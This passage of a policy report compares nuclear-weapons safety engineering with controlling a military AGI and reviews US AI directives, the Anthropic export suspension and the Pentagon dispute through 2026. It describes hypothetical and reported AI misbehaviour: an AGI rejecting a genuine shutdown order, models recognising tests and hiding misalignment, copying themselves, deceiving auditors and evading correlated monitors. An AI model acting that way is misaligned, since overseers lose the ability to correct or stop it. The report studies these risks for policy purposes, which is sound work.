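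Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, gives the same figures and explains that nobody could verify them by testing alone, because that would take far more parts than the weapons would ever need. Sandia's engineers relied instead on designs whose failures they could predict. They put the parts that cause a detonation behind barriers that keep out stray electricity. A "strong link" in the barrier opens only for a signal pattern that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce, and locks permanently if it receives a wrong one. A "weak link" is a vital component that melts well before a fire can destroy the barriers, making the weapon inoperable.

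They then combined safeguards. If two systems each fail once in 1,000 accidents, both will fail together once in a million, and adding a third equally reliable system makes it once in a billion. These figures hold only if the systems fail independently, meaning that whatever defeats one does not also tend to defeat the others.

### An AGI under military command

Writers who compare AGI with nuclear weapons usually discuss deterrence between states, as Goldstein and Salib (2025) do in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*. A brief search found nobody who had applied Feaver's dilemma to control over one's own AGI, so the comparison here is this report's own.

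An article in War on the Rocks defines "always" as launching when a legitimate authority gives the order, and "never" as not launching without a legal order. For an AGI, "always" would mean carrying out lawful orders even while an enemy jams its communications, hacks its computers and feeds it false information. "Never" would mean not acting without orders, which rules out resisting shutdown, copying itself without permission and deceiving its supervisors.

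Suppose an AGI defends the computer networks of American forces in the western Pacific when China attacks Taiwan. It has no nuclear role, because American law and a 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi call for human control of nuclear weapons, as AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes. It is allowed to repair American systems on its own but needs an order from headquarters in Hawaii to attack Chinese ones.

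Engineers have given the AGI something like a permissive action link. Its attack tools work only while it holds a valid permit, which headquarters renews with a code. China then cuts cables and jams satellites, and the AGI loses contact with Hawaii. If the lengths of such outages are exponentially distributed with a mean of four hours, an outage will outlast a newly renewed permit of T hours with probability e^(−T/4).

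| Length of permit | Chance that the outage outlasts it | Longest time that a disobedient AGI keeps its attack tools |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 78% | 1 hour |
| 6 hours | 22% | 6 hours |
| 24 hours | 0.2% | 24 hours |

The figures are invented, but commanders would face a choice of this kind. If the permit lasted one hour, China could disarm the AGI by cutting its links, and would have more reason to attack those links at the start of a war. If it lasted 24 hours, the AGI could do damage for a day before its tools stopped working. Headquarters could give the code to an officer on the spot, as Wiesner suggested, but that officer would then be the only check on the system.

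Shutdown is harder still. If China could forge a shutdown order, it could disable the American defence without using force. Engineers would therefore teach the AGI to reject suspicious orders, repair itself after tampering and keep working when parts of the network fail. Suppose the AGI then misreads an order and starts attacking a network that China also uses to command its nuclear forces. Commanders in Hawaii send a genuine shutdown order over a damaged link, but the AGI might reject it because it looks much like a forgery.

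An aligned AGI that could verify that the order was authentic would stop. One that had learned to put its mission first would have an excuse to continue, and training for "always" would have given it the skills to do so. With nuclear warheads, a lock may reduce reliability, but improving reliability does not give the warhead any ability to defeat the lock.

The officers in Hawaii might also hesitate to send the order because switching off this AGI, unlike disabling a warhead, would leave American networks undefended in the middle of an attack. The AGI could therefore stay on for too long even if it did not resist shutdown.

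### Where the comparison breaks down

All four of Wiesner's aims concerned people who might misuse or steal a weapon, and Walske's limits concerned faulty parts and accidents. Neither man had to worry that the weapon itself would try to get past its safeguards. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes how a failure of oversight could turn a powerful AI system itself into a threat. Unlike a fire stopped by a barrier, an AGI with a goal of its own might look for another way in, or persuade a tired officer to give it the code.

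Warheads also obey physics that engineers can study. The burned boards showed that Sandia's engineers had been wrong about how some materials behaved, but they could burn more boards to learn how the materials did behave, then choose a component that would reliably melt in time. AI researchers have no comparable weak link, a part of a model that is sure to stop working before the model becomes dangerous. Cutting the power comes closest, but it doesn't stop a copy running somewhere else.

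An AGI would be much easier to test than a warhead in one respect, because engineers could run it millions of times without destroying anything. About three million independent trials without a failure would give them 95% confidence that the failure rate was below one in a million. This holds only if the AGI behaves the same way in tests as it does in war. Unlike a warhead, some AI models can already tell when they are being tested. A misaligned AGI could therefore pass all three million trials and still disobey in combat.

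Copying creates another problem for any numerical standard. If the armed forces ran 10,000 copies of an AGI, each making 1,000 decisions a day, and one decision in a million led to an action nobody had ordered, there would be about ten such actions every day. Requiring two copies to approve each attack would be a weaker check than a two-person rule, because the copies would share the same flaws and be likely to make the same mistakes.

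Different models might not fail independently either, especially if their developers trained them on similar data. Suppose one monitoring system misses 1 in 1,000 dangerous actions, and a second misses a tenth of those the first missed. Together they miss 1 in 10,000. An engineer who assumed that each independently missed 1 in 1,000 would expect them to miss 1 in a million, underestimating the rate by a factor of 100.

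For some of these problems, a missile crew is a better comparison than a missile. Crew members interpret orders, and they can lie, conspire or refuse. Feaver considers people more important to nuclear command than equipment or procedures. He says every generation of strategic leaders has thought it foolhardy to remove them from the launch sequence, because they can prevent disasters as well as cause them. The armed forces have long experience of selecting people for such jobs and dividing authority among them. But they would know far less about an AGI's motives than about a lieutenant's, and an AGI might be able to make thousands of copies of itself.

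### What an AGI programme could borrow

Walske's most useful idea for AGI may be to assume that the accident has already happened. He set a limit on the chance that a bomb would detonate in a bomber crash, regardless of how likely a crash was. Researchers in AI control similarly plan for a model that may already be misaligned. A military standard could cap the chance that an AGI trying to evade its restrictions would succeed. Testers could estimate this chance by having people or other AI systems play a disobedient AGI, though a real one might find methods they missed.

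Any such standard would also have to specify its units, as Walske's did. Max Tegmark's comparison with jet engines used failures per hour, but failures per decision or per deployment might be more informative for a system with thousands of copies. The armed forces would need separate limits for ordinary operations and for conditions such as jamming, forged orders and contradictory instructions.

Someone other than the builders should judge whether a system meets the limits. Stevens recalls that the nuclear safety department Sandia set up in 1968 had some independence from the people developing the weapons. The Department of Defense sets the numerical limits, and the Department of Energy is responsible for applying them.

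Independent advice is not enough, however, if commanders can ignore it. In the 1980s safety experts wanted the new W-88 warhead for the Navy's Trident missile to contain an explosive that was less likely to go off in an accident. Burr writes that the Navy overruled them because the safer explosive would have added weight, reducing either the missile's range or the number of warheads it could carry.

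*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes stronger oversight for a government AGI programme. Congress would give a board of technical experts binding authority over decisions such as whether to train a new model or expand a system's permissions. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint. Both technical staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause.

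A hawk who cares mostly about "always" still has reason to fund such safeguards. A 1959 Sandia study warned that an accidental explosion could lead to a "disastrous curtailment of military readiness" because of public and diplomatic reactions. In January 1968 a B-52 with four nuclear weapons crashed near Thule, Greenland. None produced a nuclear explosion, but the crash scattered radioactive material, and the next day the United States permanently ended its programme of keeping armed bombers in the air. After a serious accident with a military AGI, the armed forces could likewise lose a system they had come to depend on.

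The nuclear record is least encouraging about how long it takes to adopt safer designs. Weaver writes that in 1990, more than two decades after Sandia's engineers first recommended their new safety design, only half the weapons in the stockpile had it. The armed forces kept the older weapons in service during that time, and no accident produced a nuclear explosion. Anyone who expects AGI within a few years cannot plan on having that much time to adopt safeguards, or on the same luck in avoiding a catastrophe before they are in place.

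## What presidential directives say about AI escaping control

A president can give orders about AI to the departments and armed forces that answer to him without waiting for Congress, just as John F. Kennedy ordered locks for NATO's nuclear weapons in a short memorandum in 1962. Joe Biden issued a memorandum on AI in October 2024, and Donald Trump replaced it with his own in June 2026. Both wanted the United States to stay ahead of its rivals. Neither memorandum uses the terms AGI, misalignment or loss of control, but both contain instructions that affect whether people could correct or stop a powerful AI system.

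### What Biden ordered in October 2024

Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) set three aims for the United States: to lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI, to use powerful AI for national security with appropriate safeguards, and to work with allies on international rules for AI.

Hawks would support much of Biden's directive. He told departments to bring in foreign AI experts quickly, simplify permits for data centres and their power supplies, and find the points where a foreign government could disrupt the AI supply chain. He warned that losing America's technological edge would "erode safety, human rights, and democratic norms worldwide", though he did not name China in the public text. A classified annex covered adversaries' use of AI.

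On that view, American leadership is itself a safety measure, as Aschenbrenner and Amodei also argue. Biden also called testing essential to preserving the American lead. He did not tell officials what to do if a test gave them a reason to slow an American developer down.

The AI Safety Institute, then part of the Commerce Department, had the central role in testing. Biden made it the main point of contact for AI developers and told it to arrange voluntary tests of frontier models before and after release. Within 180 days it was to test at least two models that had not yet come out, to see whether they could:

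- help people carry out cyberattacks
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons
- carry out malicious behaviour autonomously
- automate the development and deployment of other models with such capabilities

Other agencies had to test for dangers that involve secret information. Biden set the deadlines in days from 24 October 2024, which gives these dates:

| Who | Task | Deadline |
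|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Be able to run rapid classified tests of models' usefulness for cyberattacks | 21 February 2025 |
| Department of Energy | Try to build a similar capability for nuclear and radiological risks | 21 February 2025 |
| Department of Energy | Complete its first nuclear and radiological evaluations of a frontier model | 22 April 2025 |
| AI Safety Institute | Test two models, issue guidance for developers and recommend benchmarks | 22 April 2025 |
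| Energy, Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute | Plan classified tests for chemical and biological threats | 22 May 2025 |
| AI Safety Institute and Department of Energy | Send their first yearly reports to the president | 21 July 2025 |

Biden left office on 20 January 2025, before any of these deadlines. Whether the tests happened on time was therefore up to Trump's officials.

Biden also made the first tests "subject to private sector cooperation", so companies could decline them. If the institute found a dangerous capability, it could tell the developer and recommend a remedy, but it could not stop the release. It had no say over AI that the armed forces or intelligence agencies wanted to use, which those agencies would evaluate themselves.

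### How close the memorandum comes to loss of control

By a rough word count, about two-fifths of the memorandum covers testing and risk management, and about three-tenths covers promoting, protecting and adopting AI. The first figure overstates the memorandum's focus on dangerous AI, because many of the safeguards concern privacy, discrimination, poor staff training and leaks of secret data.

Biden defined AI safety as reducing harm from "malicious use, misapplication, failures, accidents, and unintended behavior". Misalignment would fall under unintended behavior. He also listed "system autonomy" among the risks the AI Safety Institute should assess, and wrote that AI could cause harm without anyone intending it.

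Two of the four capabilities in the first tests are relevant to loss of control. A model that can act maliciously and autonomously might do so because a hacker released it or because it is pursuing its own goal. A model that can develop other dangerous models is close to the red line Mark Beall described to the House China committee eight months later, an AI that builds its own successors.

But these tests covered only capability, and a severe loss of control also requires propensity and opportunity. A model that could break into other computers but would never try without an order would get the same result as one that would try at the first chance. Biden did not ask for tests of deception or resistance to shutdown, though the institute could have added them because he let it look for other risks it identified.

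The guidance for developers focused more narrowly on misuse. Three of its five required topics were about people using models to cause harm, and the other two were about safeguards and risk management in general. A developer could have followed all of it without checking whether a model would accept correction.

Biden's instructions on research were more helpful. He told eight departments and agencies to prioritise AI safety, and suggested work on interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, and formal methods, which use mathematics to prove how a program will behave. Both could help to find or prevent misalignment. Officials worried about losing control of AI could have used the memorandum to justify a good deal of useful work, but complying with it required very little.

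### Prohibited uses and the nuclear rule

On the same day, Biden released a companion framework on how national-security agencies should govern their own use of AI (Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2024). He had required it to list the uses agencies must avoid and the "high-impact" uses that needed extra care.

The framework banned agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech. It also banned them from using AI to remove humans from actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

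The nuclear rule addresses the "never" half of Peter Feaver's dilemma by making it harder for an AI to cause a launch that nobody ordered. It sensibly also covers the information a president receives, because a false warning could lead to a lawful but disastrous order. However, a human in the loop may not notice that an AI's warning is wrong. Richard Danzig expected little from this safeguard in 2018, and a persuasive misaligned AI would weaken it further.

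Agencies could go ahead with high-impact uses if they first weighed the benefits and risks, tested the system properly and trained its users, and then kept monitoring it. One such use was malicious software whose code AI could rewrite without human oversight, and which might spread by itself or behave in unintended ways. Such software comes closer to AI escaping control than anything in the memorandum, yet the framework allowed that an agency might have good reason to build it. Biden also told agencies to set up waivers for high-impact uses, so that the safeguards would not get in the way of critical missions.

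### What supporters and critics wanted changed

CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* called the memorandum by far the most comprehensive document of its kind. Safety campaigners liked its direction but wanted stronger requirements. The Future of Life Institute (2024) described it as progress and urged the government to move "from voluntary commitments toward compulsory requirements". The criticism was fair, because the developer most likely to take risks is also the one most likely to refuse a voluntary test.

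Some hawks wanted to move faster. Less than four weeks after Biden signed the memorandum, the US-China commission asked Congress for a race to AGI without any of his tests. Trump's staff later objected to the safeguards. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on Trump's replacement for Biden's memorandum called the earlier document "outdated" and said it had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and made the armed forces too dependent on single suppliers.

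Civil-liberties groups had the opposite worry. The privacy group EPIC pointed out in 2026 that Biden had emphasised human rights, civil rights and privacy, and accused Trump of paying them "lip service". EPIC and Trump's staff were arguing about how far rules should restrict the government's use of AI. Neither made much of whether the government could rely on AI to stay within any rules at all, a question the Future of Life Institute came closer to asking.

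### How Trump replaced it

As soon as Trump took office, he revoked Biden's October 2023 executive order, which had called for the memorandum. On 23 January 2025 he signed his own order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In December, he said in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that he had ended Biden's "attempt to paralyze this industry".

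Biden's memorandum nevertheless remained formally in force for more than 16 months of Trump's term, though this does not show that officials were carrying it out. The AI Safety Institute, which had the most to do under it, was renamed in June 2025 without the word "safety".

On 5 June 2026, Trump used the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to rescind the memorandum "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework and its nuclear rule. The public text does not mention nuclear weapons, though Trump also ordered a classified annex that might. American law and Biden's agreement with Xi Jinping still call for human control over nuclear weapons, so the end of the framework does not by itself allow an AI to launch them.

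Trump told agencies to adopt AI quickly and to get the most advanced commercial models "without delay". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described this as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. Trump still required agencies to test AI and respect civil liberties, but he did not repeat Biden's requirement for a list of prohibited uses. He gave officials 90 days to write a new policy for governing AI in national-security systems.

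Trump's memorandum, however, is more direct about control than Biden's. He ordered agencies to ensure that all AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defined each word. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. Controllability is the ability to monitor what a system does and "take corrective action as needed".

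Steerability is close to what alignment researchers mean by alignment, and controllability is the opposite of losing control. Trump also told agencies to prioritise research on both, and asked for standard testing methods within 120 days. Although he wanted the armed forces to move faster, he set a clearer requirement for control than the president who had written at much greater length about safety.

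This requirement may reflect what commanders need more than Trump's fear of AI. A weapon that officers cannot steer is useless to them whether or not it might escape. The memorandum does not mention harder cases, such as an AI that hides its behaviour from monitors or resists correction. Its definition of an AI incident covers malfunctions, attacks and loss of data, but not disobedience unless an official counts it as a malfunction. The memorandum also applies only to AI that national-security agencies use, so Trump's requirement would not apply if a company lost control of an AGI in its own data centre.

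One passage could make it harder to stop a misbehaving system. Trump ordered agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable or materially change an AI system that American forces depend on. He had reason to want this, because a company that could switch off a military system would have power over operations that should belong to the chain of command. But the developer is often the first to learn that a model is dangerous, and under this policy it might have to persuade an official, perhaps during a war, before it could shut the model down.

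By contrast, the AI Kill Switch Act, which Nathaniel Moran and Ted Lieu introduced the following month, would require developers to keep the ability to suspend their most powerful systems. It addresses the "never" half of the always/never dilemma, while Trump's directive addresses the "always" half. The two measures could be compatible if a company held the switch and the government decided when to use it on military systems, but the government's deadline for responding would still have to be set.

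### Voluntary review of new models

Three days before he replaced Biden's memorandum, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order on frontier models in general. In it, he wrote that advanced AI makes the country stronger but also brings "new national security considerations".

As Klare (2026) describes it in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the order has the NSA decide which models are advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily submit these models for government review before release, so that they have time to fix any flaws. The order also sets up a clearinghouse through which government and industry can find and repair software vulnerabilities.

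Biden's idea of voluntary tests before release therefore survived, but the agency now in charge specialises in code-breaking and cyber defence, so it would naturally look first for models that help hackers. Whether it also looks for models that deceive their operators probably depends on how its staff interpret the order.

Klare thinks the administration became more cautious partly because of "rogue behavior", in which advanced models got around restrictions people had placed on them. His other two reasons are the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic over who sets the limits on military AI, and the discovery that Anthropic's Mythos model was very good at finding flaws in software. The June directives clearly reflect the quarrel in their passage on companies disabling AI, and the discovery about Mythos in the clearinghouse. The evidence that rogue behavior influenced Trump is weaker, because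 his memorandum does not mention it and OpenAI did not disclose the Hugging Face break-in until July.

### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after the order on voluntary review, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about its two newest models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those it employed.

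Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for all its customers. Trump's Commerce Department had caused the shutdown of two of the most capable models in the world, a week after he told agencies to make sure that no company could disable AI the armed forces depended on.

The government has not published the letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. The first lets officials place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second lets them require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

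Both uses were new. The department had not previously treated an AI model as a controlled technology, and it had said in three published opinions that using software over the internet, without receiving the code, is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it did not yet have that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

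The letter gave no details of the danger, but Anthropic understood it to be a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Press reports summarised by Mayer Brown said another American company had warned officials that a jailbreak could unlock Mythos-like skills, including finding unknown vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen uncovered only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. The government published neither the letter nor the evidence it presumably had, so outsiders could not check who was right.

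On either account, the danger was that people would misuse a model that did what they asked. The remedy sorted users by nationality, which shows that officials were thinking of foreign users. An AI with goals of its own would be no safer if all its users were American. Nor was the remedy aimed at jailbreaks in general, which an alignment researcher might also count as a model behaving in a way its developer did not intend, since an American criminal could exploit one as easily as a Chinese spy.

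On 26 June the department allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. The same day, another developer said that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners and had given the government the partners' names. The developer had agreed to this, but it had just seen a competitor lose its newest products overnight. Companies are probably more willing to cooperate voluntarily once the government has shown that it can block their products.

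The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's commitments included detecting and dealing with security risks proactively. Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick also said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. Alignment researchers use the word differently, since a model could serve American interests and still ignore its operators.

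Anthropic objected to the process more than to the principle. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It argued that if officials recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no developer could release a new one. It is right about jailbreaks, which researchers have found in every leading model. The case for a law is even stronger if the danger is loss of control, because export rules let officials act on who uses a model or where, and a model may be dangerous even if it has no foreign users.

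The episode shows that the government can have a frontier model taken away from the public within hours. It is weaker evidence on whether anyone could stop an AI that had escaped, because Anthropic still had both models, wanted to obey the law, and only had to close its own service. The shutdown also came after the models were in use. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey that closed two days before the directive, found that the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. Its organisers did not count the directive, because it came after release.

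### Renaming AI

On 29 September 2026, the day he met AI executives at the White House, Trump signed another executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) explains that the order makes "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI in official documents. The order does not regulate superintelligence. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump's science adviser had until 28 November to draft a legal definition.

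The order requires agencies to change their vocabulary but places no requirements on developers. It identifies no danger from China, misuse or AI itself. But the new name could cause problems for people who want rules. Researchers do not use "superintelligence" to mean software that sorts a department's email. Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligent AI, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have officials prepare for it. If the government calls all AI superintelligence, such measures will need careful definitions to avoid covering all AI or none.

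The name might help people who worry about loss of control, because officials who write "super intelligence" every day may find it harder to dismiss the idea as science fiction. But those officials may also come to think that superintelligence has already arrived and turned out to be manageable.

### The accord with AI companies

The agreement Trump and the companies reached that day has more to do with control. Six companies signed it, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as participants in the meeting.

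Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that under the accord, each company will have internal controls and ways of detecting problems, review risks internally, and bring in outside auditors and evaluators (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'*, 2026). He said each company's board of directors will then independently review the auditors' reports.

Zuckerberg said the aim was to give people confidence that "the technology works in the way that we intend". That is almost a definition of alignment, and it makes the accord the clearest case of Trump signing something about the behaviour of AI itself rather than the people who use it. But the phrase could also refer only to ordinary product goals, such as an accurate chatbot and a service that stays online, which an auditor could check without asking whether the model would resist being shut down.

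The accord creates no legal rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, 2026), though Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls it "morally binding". The companies choose their own safety controls, according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* (2026).

Outside auditors would still be better than companies checking themselves, especially if the auditors have full access to the models and can publish what they find. The weakness is that, in Zuckerberg's description, a worrying report goes to the board of a company competing with the other signatories. If the board delays a release, its company bears the cost alone, and the accord changes that only if all the companies hold back when their auditors tell them to.

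Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord legally binding, which would help with that problem. Vice President JD Vance seemed less keen. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that he praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Zuckerberg called the accord a start that the whole industry could agree on, but an agreement that every company can accept is unlikely to require much of the least careful one.

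### Relying on the president

Trump has mostly talked about AI as a contest to win. He has promised American "dominance" and, in the June memorandum, a "decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". He reportedly said that a smart president is enough to rein in AI. If he believes that, it would explain why he has been willing to intervene abruptly against one company while resisting rules for all of them.

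This view has some merit. A president can act far faster than Congress, as the Commerce Department showed in June, and may be able to respond to a danger that no legislator foresaw. A hawk might add that fixed rules would bind American companies but not Chinese ones.

But a smart president would need good information to act in time. The June order does not require developers to submit their models for review, and Zuckerberg described auditors reporting to company boards but did not mention the White House. A misaligned model might also deceive the auditors, or copy itself elsewhere before the president learned of the problem.

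The president would also need to want to stop it, which would be hard if China seemed only a few months behind. And a president can cancel a predecessor's orders, as Trump did with Biden's memorandum.

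## How the Pentagon weighs speed against reliable behaviour

In June 2026 Donald Trump told national-security agencies to make sure that people could steer and correct the AI the agencies adopted. This was in tension with existing instructions at the Pentagon, the largest of those agencies. On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had told his commanders in a strategy that they must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of ...".

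### What Hegseth meant by alignment

The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, issued the strategy as a six-page memorandum. In it, Hegseth says military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and calls for an "AI-first" force. The public text does not mention AGI, loss of control or China, though it refers to a classified annex.

The sentence about alignment comes under the heading "Speed Wins", and Hegseth does not define the word. He probably meant AI that does not do quite what its operators intend, since the passage is about how fast to field AI. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper on alignment and national security, takes the sentence that way. He could also have meant that the department should not wait until all its offices agree, because elsewhere in the memorandum he uses "aligned" and "aligns" only to mean that one policy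 is consistent with another.

A political meaning is less likely. Hegseth objects to models with "ideological" tuning and wants "model objectivity" to be a main criterion for buying AI, so he would hardly have asked commanders to put up with a lack of objectivity. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, complained in the institute's *Tech leader* that this requirement confuses real technical needs with political positioning.

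If he meant the behaviour of AI, he knowingly accepted a risk that many hawks never mention. He did not say how large he thought the risk was, and "imperfect" could describe anything from a clumsy summary to an agent that resists being shut down.

Hegseth is probably right for many uses. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for generative AI, had 1.5 million daily users by June 2026, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. If it drafts a routine memo badly, someone can rewrite it. But Hegseth applied the same sentence to Agent Network, a project to develop AI agents for work ranging from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", which means carrying out the steps from finding a target to striking it.

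Hegseth's comparison is also too coarse to settle how much testing a system needs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year's delay would do 100 units of harm, while fielding the system untested would do 20 through accidents. Hegseth would be right that delay is the greater danger. But if two weeks of testing halved the harm from accidents, it would prevent 10 units of harm while the delay added about 4, so a commander could agree with Hegseth and still want those two weeks.

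### Fewer obstacles and less time to test

Several of Hegseth's orders make it harder to find out how imperfect a system's alignment is. He listed testing, evaluation and certification among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers". He also set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. In a speech quoted by Air University, the Air Force's education centre, he said barriers in these areas "are now treated as operational risks".

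Some of those barriers may be worth removing. A form that takes six months to approve and gives no information about how a model behaves does not protect against misalignment. But the board's job is to remove obstacles, and it has the power to remove useful requirements too.

Hegseth also wants the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release. CNAS gives a reason to doubt that testers can learn enough in that time. In some misalignment tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be under test, up from less than 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with recognising tests, the model misbehaved more. Test methods that worked on one model may therefore be much less informative about the next.

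CNAS calls the urgency of recent American policy appropriate, but expects alignment to matter more as AI improves, because commanders will want to give capable systems more data and authority.

The Navy adopted Hegseth's trade-off in its own strategy in August, two months after Trump's order on steerable and controllable AI. The Decoder reports that the Navy plans to run language models and AI agents on warships and with Marine units, where they must keep working when an enemy cuts communications. The always/never dilemma is hardest during such a cutoff, because headquarters could not correct an AI that the ship's crew had come to rely on.

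### The dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, but the two sides then failed to agree on how the armed forces could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. In his January strategy, Hegseth extended the Pentagon's position to all AI services, ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for them within 180 days.

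After the talks broke down, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for organisations from unfriendly countries. He used two separate legal designations, so Anthropic had to challenge them in two courts.

| 2026 | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| March | Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocks one designation | Anthropic asks the court to review the other |
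| April | | The court refuses to suspend the designation but speeds up the case |
| August | Lin rules the designation unlawful | |
| September | | The court upholds the other designation by two votes to one |

Judge Lin thought the government was punishing a critic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her as writing in the ruling that the "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check". She pointed out that the Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which did not fit a "genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur".

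Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* that the Washington case concerned a 2018 law on security in government supply chains. In April, while the United States was fighting Iran, the judges weighed the financial harm to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to eNCA's *US court expedites Anthropic's legal battle with Department of War*.

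On 25 September the same court ruled for the Pentagon (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had sufficient grounds to consider Claude's continued use in its systems a national-security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The ruling did not overturn Lin's, because it dealt with a different law, but it left the Pentagon a valid legal ground for barring Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

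The Pentagon's conduct partly supports Lin's doubts. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that officials told contractors to purge Anthropic's products, then told them within a month that they could disregard the instruction for the time being. The armed forces also reportedly used Claude to analyse targets and plan strikes in the war with Iran. Officials who seriously expected sabotage would presumably have wanted Claude removed at once. But a department at war may keep using a tool it distrusts because it has no replacement ready.

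### Misalignment or the right to give orders

The main quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about who may limit a lawful order. Anthropic would have objected to mass surveillance even if Claude always did exactly what its users intended, since an obedient AI would be better at it. If Anthropic had given up both its limits, the Pentagon could have used Claude as it liked, but it would have had no better evidence that Claude would behave as intended.

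In May the Pentagon signed agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, for "lawful operational use" on classified networks. According to The Decoder, OpenAI cites red lines similar to Anthropic's but relies on contract terms and technical safeguards to maintain them. The Pentagon could apparently work with a company that shared Anthropic's worries, as long as the company did not make the Pentagon accept Anthropic's policy as a condition.

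Autonomous weapons are a partial exception. A company might oppose them because it thinks only people should decide to kill, or because it doubts that its model is reliable enough to make that decision unsupervised. The second reason concerns how AI behaves. CNAS writes that the confrontation came partly from differing views on how to deal with reliability and alignment in military systems.

The Pentagon also worried about Claude's behaviour. Judging by Lin's ruling, officials argued that Anthropic might tamper with its own software. This is a suspicion of people rather than of AI, and hawks have the same suspicion of Chinese developers.

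Officials could worry about both a company's objections and its model's behaviour. CNAS lists "inappropriate whistleblowing", in which an AI decides by itself to report what its operators are doing, as one form misalignment might take in national security. An official who heard Anthropic object to surveillance might wonder whether Claude had learned to object too. An "any lawful use" term would not prevent the model from objecting, because it binds only the company.

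CNAS also thinks military AI may be harder to align than civilian AI. Developers usually train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. A military model may have to withhold information from users without clearance, deceive an enemy and assist in the use of force, but only with authority. Whichever side wins in court, developers will still have to work out how to train a model to deceive an enemy but never its own commander.

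### Emil Michael's answer to Jacob Coxon

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic engineer, wrote on social media that AI insiders believed the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing to build a self-improving superintelligence. The first post had more than 150 million views within days.

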